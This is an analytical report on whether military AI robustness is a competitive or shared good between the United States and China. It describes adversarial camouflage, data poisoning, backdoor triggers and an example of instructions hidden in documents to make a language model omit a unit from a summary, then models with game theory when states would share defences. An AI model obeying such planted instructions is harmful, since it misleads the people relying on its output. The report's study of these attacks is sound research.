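# Adversarial robustness of military AI as a competitive good between the United States and China

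## What robustness means in war, and the claim to be tested

Adversarial robustness is an AI system's ability to keep working when an intelligent opponent tries to make it fail. Researchers have worked on the problem for about twenty years. The first known attack through corrupted training data, in 2006, targeted software that wrote signatures for computer worms. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject published between 2021 and July 2024. Much of that work concerns civilian targets such as spam filters, face recognition and chatbots.

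An army, like a bank, wants its own AI to be robust, but it also has an interest in its adversary's AI being fragile. That interest is no longer remote, since basic autonomy already guides drones in Ukraine, according to the reports that *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), draws on. The United States and China are military rivals, but their governments also talk to each other about making AI safe. This is awkward because robustness, which sounds like a part of safety, may also help one side defeat the other.

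### Reliability, robustness and brittleness

Suppose a reconnaissance drone carries a camera and an image classifier, a program that gives each picture a label such as "truck", "tank" or "empty road". The classifier learned the statistical patterns that go with each label from thousands of labelled photographs. When the drone flies into fog, its pictures come out grey and flat, unlike any of the training photographs, and the classifier labels a column of armoured vehicles "empty road". This is a failure of reliability, which is how well a system works when nobody is trying to make it fail.

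A week later the sky is clear and the drone passes over the same column. The enemy has since painted its vehicles with a pattern its engineers designed to cause a misclassification, and the drone's system again labels the scene "empty road". This time the failure is one of robustness. A system is brittle when an opponent can defeat it by choosing small or unusual changes to what reaches its sensors.

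The two mornings look the same to the drone's operator, but the errors have different sources. Fog settles on tanks and empty roads alike, so testers can estimate how often it will spoil a picture and report an average. An opponent searches for pictures that the classifier gets wrong and then supplies those. Suppose the classifier errs on one picture in ten thousand. That excellent average offers little protection once the enemy knows which pattern causes the error and can paint it on every vehicle. Vassilev and colleagues treat accuracy as average-case performance and robustness as worst-case performance. They exclude flaws that arise without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, from their subject.

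People who buy AI for the US armed forces face both problems. In *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), a panel transcript from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Army's Alex Miller described optics that behave differently in the field because light bounces off moisture and sand. The moderator, Gregory Allen, added that the adversary is also "not going to hold constant". Kuntz, in *Artificial Intelligence and War*, traces the ordinary errors to flaws in the training data, the algorithm or the user's reading of the result, and wants the Defense Department to build tools that measure and reduce them.

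*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a paper from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, separates the two properties. The researchers dressed computer-rendered people in patterns resembling military splinter camouflage, each made of 256 coloured cells. In one set of patterns, the cells were in random positions. In the other, an optimisation program had moved the cells, without changing their colours, to make a widely used detector perform as badly as possible. The researchers scored the detector from 0 to 1 on finding the people and locating them exactly. With one palette of night colours, it scored 0.70 against the random patterns and 0.26 against the optimised ones. The detector was defeated by an arrangement of cells that had to be deliberately searched for, not by odd clothing alone.

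The result is fragile, and the researchers have not yet printed the patterns on cloth. Repainting an optimised pattern in other colours removed most of the effect, and pasting patches onto people in ordinary photographs lowered the score by only 0.02 to 0.06.

Wartime practice is cruder. In autumn 2023 satellite images showed Russian bombers at Engels-2 air base with tyres laid across their wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) reported an explanation from Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. The article gives no count of missiles that missed, so the case shows what Russian crews were probably attempting but not how well it worked. Still, real attackers do seem to favour simple methods. Vassilev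 and colleagues describe a study in which attackers evaded a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages by cropping, masking and blurring images, without using optimisation.

Moore's larger complaint was about how long retraining takes. If it takes six months to retrain a model to recognise aircraft with tyres on their wings, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. Robustness in war therefore depends partly on how fast each side can adapt, which a test on the day of delivery can't measure.

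Vassilev and colleagues judge that designing models that resist deceptive inputs and stay accurate remains an open problem. The best-known defence is to train a model on examples of attacks labelled with the right answers, but this usually reduces its accuracy on ordinary inputs. A drone trained to resist deceptive paint may therefore do slightly worse when no one is trying to fool it. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares these weaknesses to hardware faults, which are much harder to repair than ordinary software faults. He is more hopeful about safeguards outside the model, such as a second sensor or a person who can overrule the label. Researchers are also working on attacks that could get past the human check. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026),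 from Carnegie Mellon University, presents a method intended to produce vehicle camouflage that deceives the detector but looks unremarkable to a human observer.

### The main kinds of attack

Counter-AI is the military name for action that aims to deceive, corrupt or disable an opponent's AI. Four kinds of attack matter most here.

Deceptive inputs are pictures, sounds or texts that an opponent has altered so that the system gets them wrong. The painted vehicles are an example. An opponent who controls what passes in front of the drone's camera can deceive the drone without having access to it.

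In data poisoning, the opponent tampers with the examples a system learns from. If the drone's makers gather training photographs from the public internet, an enemy could post misleading ones there, and the classifier would learn the error and repeat it in the field.

A hidden trigger, also called a backdoor or trojan, lets a system work normally until a certain signal appears, then makes it behave as the attacker chose. Lohn imagines a supply program that halves the usual shipment of tank oil to Syria whenever more than 10,000 screws went to Kazakhstan the month before.

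Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can follow instructions planted in the documents they process. An enemy who expects a model to summarise captured papers or web pages can hide an instruction in them, for instance to leave a certain unit out of the summary.

Planted instructions are a military concern because defence staff already use language models. AFCEA, the armed forces communications association, reports that the US defence department's GenAI.mil service offers Google's Gemini and that officials planned to add Grok and ChatGPT. Current defences against planted instructions are incomplete, and Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume such attacks can succeed when building their systems.

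Attacks vary in how much the attacker must know about the target system. Lohn took a photograph of a Georgetown building that a common classifier had labelled a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. After he made changes that a person would hardly notice, the classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. The program that made the changes had fewer than 20 lines of code and ran in about a second. But Lohn had an exact copy of the classifier, which he likens to recovering a crashed spy drone and designing camouflage against others of the same kind. The altered picture would still have a good chance of fooling classifiers he had no copy of, but it would be harder to make them answer "triceratops" in particular. An army without a copy of the enemy's system can cause an error in it but has much less control over which error.

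### Competitive goods and shared goods

A competitive good is worth less to one state when its rival has more of it. Night-vision equipment, for example, is worth most to an army whose enemy cannot see in the dark. A shared good benefits each state when the other has it, just as navigation lights on one ship help other ships avoid hitting it.

Robustness can be a competitive good or a shared one, depending on who is attacking. If the drone is Chinese and is flying over a disputed stretch of sea, American crews might paint their boats to defeat its classifier. Every improvement in that classifier then puts the United States at a disadvantage, and robustness is a competitive good. But a third party, such as an armed group that wants the two powers to fight, might instead disguise a fishing boat so that the drone labels it an American missile craft. In that case the United States would very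 much want the same software to have the same robustness.

Most of the difficulty arises because a defence cannot be limited to attackers of one nationality. Training that hardens the drone against the saboteur's pattern will probably also harden it to some degree against the US Navy's. Washington therefore cannot have protection against the saboteur without losing some of its own ability to fool the drone.

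Even its own attack on a Chinese AI system could harm the United States. Spillover harm is damage that one state's AI failure does to the other state, for example through an accidental clash. Paint on a boat might cause a Chinese drone to overlook it, which would help the United States, but it might instead cause the drone to label the boat as something more threatening. An attacker without a copy of the drone's classifier has limited control over which error occurs.

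Reliability, like robustness, can be either a competitive or a shared good, which discussions of "accident avoidance" tend to overlook. During a war, the United States gains when fog blinds a Chinese drone. In peacetime or a crisis, the same blindness endangers everyone, because a misidentified airliner or patrol boat could start the fighting. Robustness differs because a rival can exploit brittleness at a time of its choosing, whereas no commander can schedule fog. Helping a rival with robustness may therefore mean giving up a planned attack, rather than just some of the chance advantages that come from its unreliability.

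### The claim in four premises

Think-tank analysts noticed early on that a state might both want and fear the safety of a rival's military AI. The argument for the pessimistic conclusion has the following steps.

1. Each side gains in war from its rival's brittleness.
2. Knowledge of how to make AI robust helps whoever holds it.
3. Each side therefore keeps that knowledge secret.
4. Robustness therefore cannot serve as a ground for cooperation between the two, while the avoidance of accidents can.

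A rival's brittleness is a gain only if the advantage from deceiving its systems exceeds the spillover harm when they go wrong. A formal model can show under what conditions it does, but strategic argument is needed to judge whether a war between the United States and China would meet them. There is good evidence that soldiers and engineers expect a gain. Lohn finds it easy to imagine governments benefiting from manipulating an adversary's AI. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer work as a decoy because advanced algorithms would discount it, and The War Zone links American interest in better deception to the growth of Chinese surveillance. *VFACamou* (2026), which designs clothing meant to evade detectors on drones, cites shielding military personnel as a motivation. These are expectations, and none of the sources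 measures the advantage of deceiving a machine in battle or subtracts the harm that might result.

Machine-learning experiments can test the premise about knowledge. They can show whether a method that protects one side's models would protect the other's, and whether an attack on one side's models also works on the other's. If the attack does work on both, a state that keeps a weakness in its rival's models secret may have the same weakness in its own. "Knowledge" here covers both specific facts, such as that tyres defeat a particular seeker, and general methods, such as how to train any classifier to resist deception. The fact about tyres is valuable only while the enemy keeps using them, whereas a general method stays useful for longer and applies more widely. Attack and defence are also hard to separate. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* presents its patterns both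 as possible camouflage for friendly forces and as a tool that defence organisations can use to find weaknesses in their own detectors.

The evidence on secrecy is what the two militaries fund, publish and classify, and what states did in the past with technology that protected its owner. A former head of digital transformation at the CIA, writing in The Cipher Brief in 2025, describes a race over counter-AI that unfolds "largely beyond public view". The same writer calls for international standards and for ways to share intelligence about new attacks, but does not propose sharing it with China. A good deal is already public. The Fraunhofer researchers presented their camouflage at a military conference in Bath in May 2026 and put the code online, and anyone in Beijing can download the American government's guide to attacks and defences. If the premise is that robustness research in general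 is secret, it is false, but it may well be true of particular systems in service, their training data and their known failures. Moore called the tyres an "unclassified example", which suggests that there are classified ones.

The remaining step runs from secrecy to the impossibility of cooperation, and expert assessments and the diplomatic record bear most directly on it. This step is weaker than it looks, because two states can cooperate without exchanging methods. Lohn argues that the United States has the most to lose if AI is open to attack, because it has so much to gain from the technology, and that restraint may therefore suit it. Even if states go on attacking each other's military AI in a conflict, he sees some benefit in clear lines against attacking civilian systems and critical infrastructure. Such an agreement would not reveal how to harden a drone. The other half of the premise,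 which concerns accidents, also needs checking. If the two countries have cooperated no more on accidents than on robustness, then something other than the competitive value of robustness is probably holding them back.

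## A model of when a state wants its rival's AI to be robust

The simple algebraic model below shows what determines whether a state's gain from its rival's brittle AI exceeds the spillover harm. The model is original to this report and uses invented numbers. It can show which quantities matter and whether each raises or lowers the net gain, but not whether the gain actually exceeds the harm for the United States or China.

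### One term for war, one for accidents

Take two states, A and B. Their robustness levels are r_A and r_B, each a number between 0 (any opponent can make the state's AI fail) and 1 (no opponent can). A's payoff is

wV · r_A / (r_A + r_B) − aL · (2 − r_A − r_B)

The part before the minus sign is the war term. In it, w is the chance of war over some period, such as a year, and V is what winning would be worth to A. The fraction r_A / (r_A + r_B) is A's chance of winning, which is one half when the two sides' AI is equally robust. Ships, geography and allies also help decide wars, so V is best read as the part of the prize that depends on whose AI is more robust.

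The part after the minus sign is the accident term. 2 − r_A − r_B is the two sides' combined lack of robustness. Each unit of missing robustness adds a to the probability of an accident, meaning a clash that neither government wanted, and L is A's loss from an accident. The drone that mistakes a disguised fishing boat for an American missile craft could start one. V and L are in the same units, so they can be compared directly.

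B's robustness appears in both terms. Greater robustness makes A less likely to win a war but also makes an accident less likely, and logic alone does not determine which effect is larger.

Suppose both states have a robustness of 0.5, with w = 0.02, V = 100 and a = 0.001. The chance of war is then one in fifty. Each state falls 0.5 short of full robustness, for a total shortfall of 1, so the chance of an accident is one in a thousand.

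### What a rise in the rival's robustness does to A

If B's robustness rises slightly and nothing else changes, A's payoff changes at the rate

−wV · r_A / (r_A + r_B)² + aL

The negative part of the rate is A's loss in war. A's chance of winning is its share of the total robustness, so it falls as r_B rises. The positive part is the benefit of fewer accidents. With the numbers above, the rate is −1 + 0.001L, which is negative when L is below 1,000 and positive when L is above 1,000.

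The same holds for a larger change, such as a rise in B's robustness from 0.5 to 0.6. A's chance of winning a war drops from 50 percent to about 45.5 percent, which leaves A worse off by about 0.09. The chance of an accident drops from 0.001 to 0.0009, which is worth 0.05 to A if L is 500 and 0.5 if L is 5,000. A therefore prefers that B stay brittle if L is 500, but prefers the improvement if L is 5,000.

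At the turning point the accident has to be ten times as bad for A as victory is good. That sounds like a high bar, but it comes from the invented probabilities. In general A starts to want a more robust rival when

L / V = (w / a) · r_A / (r_A + r_B)²

Here war is twenty times as likely as an accident per unit of missing robustness, and the last fraction is 0.5, so their product is ten. The turning point would fall from 1,000 to 100 if war were one-tenth as likely, and rise to 10,000 if it were ten times as likely. A false alarm in a nuclear early-warning system is an obvious example of a very large L, while a damaged patrol boat is a small one.

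The turning point also depends on the starting level of robustness. It is 2,000 when both states have a robustness of 0.25 and 625 when both have 0.8. A given improvement changes the odds of war more when both sides' systems are less robust. A state therefore has most to gain from its rival's brittleness early on, while robust AI is still scarce.

The war term probably understates the competition, because it counts military strength only if fighting breaks out. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models two states whose arms also influence how they settle disputes without fighting. Suppose the two states in the illustration also have peacetime disputes worth 1 in total, a hundredth of V, and settle them in proportion to their robustness. These stakes are small, but they arise nearly every year because the chance of peace is 0.98. A therefore loses a further 0.49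 for each unit rise in B's robustness, and the turning point moves from 1,000 to 1,490.

### Share or keep

A state that wants its rival to be more robust will not necessarily help it. Suppose A and B each make a different discovery, and each discovery adds one small unit of robustness to any state that has it, so a state with both gains two units. Each state uses its own discovery in any case and decides only whether to share it with the other.

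At L = 500, a unit of robustness for A raises A's payoff by 1.5, with 1.0 from better odds in war and 0.5 from fewer accidents. A unit for B lowers A's payoff by 0.5. If both share, each side gains two units and A ends up with 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0. The other entries in the table are calculated the same way. They are A's payoffs per unit of robustness, measured from the position before either discovery.

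| | L = 0 | L = 500 | L = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 0 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Both keep | 0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| A keeps, B shares | 1 | 2.5 | 16 |
| A shares, B keeps | −1 | 0.5 | 14 |

When L = 0, accidents cause no loss, so only the odds of winning a war matter and the game is zero-sum. Swapping discoveries leaves those odds unchanged, so the two states have nothing to negotiate about.

At L = 5,000, sharing is best for A whatever B does. If B shares its discovery, A gets 20 by sharing its own and 16 by keeping it. If B keeps its discovery, A gets 14 by sharing and 10 by keeping. A would therefore share its discovery even without a treaty or anything in return.

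When L = 500, A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Keeping its discoveries earns A an extra 0.5 whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore keep their discoveries and get 1.0 each, although they would each get 2.0 if neither did.

The dilemma holds across the whole range between the other two cases. For equally robust states, moving from "both keep" to "both share" leaves the odds of war unchanged and lowers the chance of an accident, so each gains 2aL per unit. Both states therefore gain from the exchange whenever L is above zero, but if L is below 1,000, neither will share on its own.

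At L = 500, each side gains from the other's brittleness and keeps its knowledge secret, yet both would be better off with an exchange. Secrecy therefore does not by itself show that cooperation is impossible, but neither side has a way to make sure that the other delivers.

Lieshout (1992) argues in *Neo-institutional realism* that cooperation is easier in a group small enough for its members to notice when one of them fails to perform. Two states make the smallest possible group, but a laboratory that withholds its best method for hardening a classifier leaves no trace. This makes cheating harder to detect than it is under a limit on missile silos, which are easier to count. Under an agreement to share such methods, state B could hand over a minor discovery, keep a major one and claim to have complied.

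The two states may also differ in how much they fear an accident. If L is 5,000 for A and 500 for B, then A, which fears an accident more, will share and B will keep. A then gets 14, which is better than the 10 it would get by keeping too, and B gets 2.5. A cannot credibly threaten to withhold its help, because withholding would hurt A more than B's refusal to share does.

B might also find A's discovery for itself. If there is an even chance that it will, the advantage A can expect to protect by keeping the discovery secret is halved, and so is the number of additional accidents it can expect to prevent by sharing it. A's preference therefore stays the same, but the choice matters less. Models of governments that hoard software flaws address a related problem: a state's own systems may contain the flaw it is hoarding.

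### When one side is ahead

Two equally robust states can exchange discoveries without changing either side's chance of winning a war. But suppose A leads, with a robustness of 0.8 to B's 0.4, which gives A a two-thirds chance of winning. If each side then gains 0.1, to 0.9 and 0.5, A's chance falls to about 64 percent, because the same gain is proportionally larger for the side that started with less.

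When both sides make the same small gain, A's payoff changes by −0.556 + 0.002L per unit. A therefore loses from an equal exchange at L = 200 (−0.156 per unit) and gains at L = 500 (+0.444). It breaks even when L is about 278. Below that, A faces no dilemma because it prefers that both sides keep their discoveries to themselves. As the leader, A also needs a higher L than B before it would give its discovery away unconditionally, about 1,111 compared with about 556.

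Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) list this behavior among the risks of joint safety research. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, they note that a state ahead in strategic AI, or one that others think is ahead, may refuse to cooperate for fear that its rival will improve relative to it.

The leader's loss, however, depends on the choice of formula. The illustration makes the odds of war depend on the ratio between the two levels of robustness. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses the logistic, another standard formula, in which only the gap between the two sides' performance matters. Raising the levels from 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 0.5 keeps the gap the same, so the leader's odds don't change. With this formula in the illustration, the leader gains from an equal exchange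 at any L above zero.

The logistic formula also reverses the result about giving discoveries away. If its steepness is set so that equal states have the same turning point as before, 1,000, a leader with 0.8 against its rival's 0.4 gives its discovery away once L passes about 856. This is earlier than an equal state would, because each extra unit changes a state's chance of winning less when it is already likely to win. Nobody has shown which formula better describes a contest between an American and a Chinese targeting system, so the claim that the leader has the most reason to keep a discovery to itself is weaker than it looks.

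A leader that loses from an equal exchange might still accept an unequal one. At L = 200, A loses 0.156 per unit from a joint gain, but B gains 0.956, so B could compensate A and still come out well ahead. Stafford and Trager model a bargain of this kind in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), in which the laggard promises not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, but when the rewards for coming first are high, it averts a race only if the gap between the two states falls within certain limits.

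### Does resisting attack also prevent accidents?

Every result so far assumes that a unit of robustness that makes B's systems harder to attack also makes them less likely to cause an accident, so the same r appears in both terms of the payoff. If a defence stops attacks but does nothing about accidents, its aL is zero and only the loss in war remains. Each unit B gains lowers A's payoff by 1.0, however large L is. Mutual sharing between equals then benefits neither side, and the game is zero-sum.

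Some defences plausibly serve both purposes, such as training the drone to recognise a boat that a saboteur has disguised. But other accidents involve no attacker, and training against painted patterns may not help a drone in fog. Such training also usually lowers ordinary accuracy, so it can do harm rather than good by making the drone harder for A's navy to deceive and slightly more likely to misidentify an airliner on its own.

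There is little evidence on how often the two properties go together in military systems. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe touch on the question in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a model of states racing to deploy a risky technology. They allow that designing a weapon for the greatest advantage over an adversary might also reduce some shared risks, but expect a trade-off to remain on others. They assume this trade-off to justify building the model and do not measure it.

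The model can be extended by giving each technique two scores, g for how much it strengthens B against A in war and c for how much it reduces accidents. The original model sets both to 1. The effect on A when B has the technique becomes −g + 0.001cL, and the turning point becomes 1,000 · g / c. A hardening method that has its full effect in war but only a fifth as much effect on accidents (g = 1, c = 0.2) has a turning point of 5,000. A method that helps a classifier in fog might score 0.3 on g, since armies do fight in fog, and 1 on c, which gives a turning point of 300.

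Whether a technique is suitable for cooperation thus depends on the ratio of its two effects, not on whether it is classed as robustness or accident avoidance. A defence against saboteurs who want to start a war could have a better ratio than an all-weather targeting sensor, even though the defence is classed as robustness and the sensor as reliability.

### The older quarrel about relative gains

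Political scientists debated a general form of this problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Joseph Grieco made the pessimistic case in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). The paper belongs to the realist school, which holds that states have to look after their own security because no authority stands above them to protect them. Grieco argues, as Lieshout quotes him, that a state's basic aim in any relationship is to stop others from improving their relative capabilities. A state will therefore turn down an arrangement that brings it large absolute gains if its partner would gain more.

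Grieco also proposed a formula in which a state's satisfaction is its own payoff minus k times the amount by which its partner's payoff exceeds its own. The factor k measures how sensitive the state is to that gap. Lieshout gives an example in which a state would get 25 from a deal and its partner 60. With k = 0.7, the state's satisfaction is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it accepts. This result is hard to reconcile with Grieco's own rule, under which the state should refuse because its partner gains more.

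Lieshout also objects that the rule leaves out what happens if there is no deal. He imagines a state that resents how much an ally will gain from an alliance, but joins because it would otherwise be destroyed. The illustration has a milder version at L = 5,000, where A gets 14 and B gets 16 if only A shares. Under Grieco's rule, A would refuse because B gets more, and would end up with 10.

Grieco's formula makes A slower to give. If k measures how much A minds gaps between its rival's gains and its own, the turning point for a gift between equals rises from 1,000 to 1,000 × (1 + 2k), which is 2,400 when k = 0.7. An even exchange between equals opens no gap, so it remains worthwhile at any L above zero.

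*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) uses a simple game to trace states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face, so theorists need not build that concern into states' preferences. The war term here works the same way. A has no interest in B's payoff as such and minds B's robustness only because B might use it against A. If the chance of war is zero, A's objection disappears even though its preferences stay the same.

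Anything that makes war less likely should therefore make sharing easier. An essay on the website E-IR argues that cooperation is unlikely unless war would bring heavy losses. In the illustration, if the prospect of enormous losses deters both sides and cuts w, the chance of war, from 0.02 to 0.002, the turning point falls from 1,000 to 100. Two nuclear powers might therefore be better partners than two weaker states that dislike each other just as much. But the formula treats w as fixed, and a government with more robust AI may be more willing to fight. If A expects this of B, it has a further reason to keep its discoveries to itself.

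Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, examined how far the pessimists' conclusion holds if states do pursue relative gains. He found that this pursuit impedes cooperation between two states, but matters much less if their game was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and less again with more than two competitors. The illustration supports his point about the starting game, since at L = 5,000 A is still willing to share when k is 0.7. But at L = 2,000 the same k makes A reluctant to share when it would otherwise be willing, so relative gains can still impede cooperation in such a game. The presence of other competitors would do little to reduce this effect in a war over Taiwan or the South China Sea, because the United States and China would each be chiefly concerned with the other.

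Neither reply satisfied Grieco. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), he objected that Snidal's assumptions sidestepped the realist arguments. He thought Powell's model constructive, but said it left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. That omission is a problem for the illustration too. A government may fear that a rival's gain will cost it allies, prestige or leverage in talks as well as battles, and Fearon's point about disputes settled without fighting makes that fear more specific.

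The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) argues that the choice between the two kinds of gain is more confusing than helpful, because dividing a good is always relative. Its example, which supports this view, is a territorial dispute between India and China, in which any land one country keeps is land the other lacks. Two states cannot both win a war against each other, but both benefit from avoiding an accident. The practical question is how much a given piece of research affects the chance of victory and how much it affects the risk of accidents.

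### What the race models add

The illustration assumes that B gives up nothing to gain robustness, because a discovery makes it stronger and safer at once. Published models of technology races assume instead that more safety means less performance. Both descriptions can be true of the same drone, since hardening it might make it stronger and safer but delay its delivery by a year.

In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states race to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and any increase in safety lowers its performance in the race by the same amount. The winner deploys the technology. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the technology has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster for everyone. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, and a disaster is worth 0. If its rival wins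 safely, a state gets a value in between, which is lower when what the researchers call enmity is greater.

In one version of the model, both states' choices determine the common risk, much as in the accident term. The states share responsibility for the risk but exchange no knowledge. Both invest less in safety than when only the winner's choice counts, because each receives only part of the benefit of its own caution. If neither state knows its own capability, enmity is 0.9, and winner and loser contribute equally to the risk, each state's safety is 45 percent lower, unless it was already at the maximum.

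The same model is partly relevant to secrecy, because a state that hands over a hardening method also shows its rival how advanced it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states compete less when they learn that the gap between them is wide, but cut safety sharply to get ahead when they learn that it is narrow. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of victory. At the settings they plot, open knowledge is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

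In the illustration, too, A has less reason to share when robustness is more decisive. If the odds of winning a war depend on each side's robustness raised to the power m, then between equal states, A's loss from an accident has to reach 1,000 × m before A wants B to improve. With m = 3, that threshold is 3,000, and a 10 percent advantage in robustness counts for about as much as a 33 percent advantage does with m = 1. The value of m would be small in a war where each side's AI is one factor among dozens, and large if a single successful deception could blind a whole network.

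*Safety Not Guaranteed* raises a different objection, that help with safety can make disaster more likely. In each period of its model, a state either waits or deploys some version of the technology. Extra capability improves a state's chance of winning the race, but it also raises the risk of a disaster from which neither side is safe. Waiting brings knowledge, and with enough knowledge a state can deploy safely. Making the most powerful version somewhat safer lowers the chance that each deployment ends in disaster, but a state that had been holding back may decide that the risk is now acceptable. Economists call this response risk compensation, and it can outweigh the benefit of safer deployments.

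Suppose A helps B raise its robustness from 0.5 to 0.6, so that B's shortfall from full robustness drops from 0.5 to 0.4. If B responds to the improvement by flying 25 percent more drones, the chance of an accident from B's side returns to its original level, because 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5. A has then strengthened its rival and gained nothing. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which in their account major powers had held back for fear of horrific mistakes. After a partial advance in safety, governments might field them while the remaining risk was still substantial.

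The researchers find that whether sharing a safety improvement lowers the risk depends on the level of enmity. When enmity is high, states may already be willing to deploy their most dangerous systems, so the improvement can't make them less cautious and it lowers the risk. When enmity is low, a small improvement is more likely to raise the risk, and they suggest that it may be better to wait until the research can reduce the danger substantially. They also find that high enmity makes a laggard reckless if it is close enough to have a chance of winning. It may deploy a technology it barely understands, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

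Hostility therefore has two opposing effects. A hostile rival is less likely to respond to help by taking new risks, because it is already taking them, and helping it catch up may make both countries safer. But hostility also raises w and V, and therefore how much the helper loses if war comes.

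## Strategic arguments for wanting a rival's AI to hold up, or to fail

The model held the chance of war fixed, but strategists mostly argue about how a rival's robustness would change it, for instance by making false alarms rarer or removing a temptation to move first. If they are right, a state could want a more robust rival even well below the model's payoff threshold, or refuse to help one even well above it. Most of their claims rest on reasoning about how governments would behave. Two wargames offer some evidence, although neither was designed to test robustness.

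### Deceiving a rival's warning system

Suppose China uses a classifier to help judge whether a flash seen by a satellite is a missile launch. A third party that wanted China and the United States to fight could try to feed the classifier false signs of an American attack. Americans might then die in a war their government did nothing to start, so the United States has a strong reason to want the Chinese classifier to resist this kind of deception.

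*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that opposes a race to build human-level AI, lists the manipulation of military AI as one way a nuclear war could start. It cites a 2018 warning by Geist and Lohn that an adversary could subvert decisions by influencing the AI systems that inform them. Faster decisions add to the danger by leaving leaders less time to notice a mistake or use a hotline. The paper says AI might also improve such decisions if its makers train it to be especially reliable.

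The main reply is that the attack would be very hard to carry out. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, Lindsay thinks most nuclear-armed states can mount some cyber operations against nuclear command systems, but that the difficulty of gaining remote access and covert control "cannot be overstated". A third nuclear power is therefore a more plausible culprit than a terrorist group. An attacker who alters what the sensors detect needs no access to the network, but would probably have to fool satellites and ground radar at the same time. If Washington and Beijing keep their 2024 pledge on human control of nuclear use, a person would also have to believe the false data, which gives some protection, though officers can be deceived too.

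Nobody has a good estimate of how likely such a deception is, so the argument rests on how much a nuclear war would cost.

This argument also covers only one of the two errors a warning system can make. A third party trying to start a war needs the system to raise a false alarm, but an American planner who wanted the option of destroying China's nuclear forces on the ground would need it to miss a real attack. Resistance to false alarms is therefore a shared good, while resistance to missed attacks is partly a competitive one. Training a classifier to reject fake launches may well also help it recognise disguised real ones, so the United States might not be able to encourage resistance to false alarms without also making a real attack harder to hide.

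### Fear of a hidden flaw

A state may behave dangerously merely because it suspects a flaw in its AI. If its generals believe that an enemy can blind their command system, they may want to strike while it still works. Ashton Carter, later US defense secretary, warned of this during the Cold War. The generals might instead give local commanders, or a machine, the authority to launch, so that an attack on the capital could not prevent retaliation. Both responses endanger the rival, which would be safer if the system were robust and the state that owns it knew that it was.

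*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame that tested a closely related argument with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional state in two crises, one milder than the other, against an equally strong nuclear rival. The researchers randomly assigned each team to learn that hackers could get into its own nuclear command system, that it had a way into the rival's, both, or neither. They then looked at whether teams used nuclear weapons, put them on alert, delegated or automated the decision to launch, or attacked the rival's nuclear forces.

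Fear of their own weakness gave the teams no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first, but it did encourage them to delegate or automate, which makes an accidental launch more likely. The greater danger came from having a way into the rival's system, which made teams overconfident and more willing to target the rival's nuclear forces.

The game thus supports the fear of delegation but not the fear of an early strike. It also weakens the case for wanting a rival's AI to be brittle, because an American government that knew of a flaw in China's command system might take larger risks. It is uncertain how far these results apply to AI, since the flaw in the game was an ordinary hacking weakness. *Wargames as Data* (2023) also notes that the teams did not play against live opponents, which muted the consequences of their choices. They may therefore have taken risks that a real cabinet would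 avoid.

Where a flaw sits in the network probably matters as well. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that highly centralised command or information-processing nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complex and entangled networks make inadvertent escalation more likely. A single AI model that merged every sensor feed would be such a centralised node, and its owner would have more reason to panic over a suspected flaw in it than over one in a single radar.

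Because the danger comes from what the owner believes about its AI, a better method for hardening classifiers would reassure only those who could check that it worked. Telling a rival about a flaw without offering a fix could even increase the danger.

### Weapons that can only answer an attack

Robust AI might also let one state reassure another. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could avoid provoking a preventive war if other countries feared that powerful AI would soon let it overwhelm them. One of their more speculative answers is the active shield, a weapon with built-in limits on offensive use. In the strictest version, the weapon stays locked until its own sensors and software indicate that an enemy has attacked, so its owner can't use it to strike first.

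The lock is useful only if nobody can deceive it. An American commander could feed the system false evidence of a Chinese attack to release the weapon, and China could hide a real attack to keep the weapon locked. Patell and Guest identify both as problems of adversarial robustness when a machine-learning model judges whether an attack has occurred. China would therefore have a reason to want an American military AI to be robust, at least against deception by the Americans.

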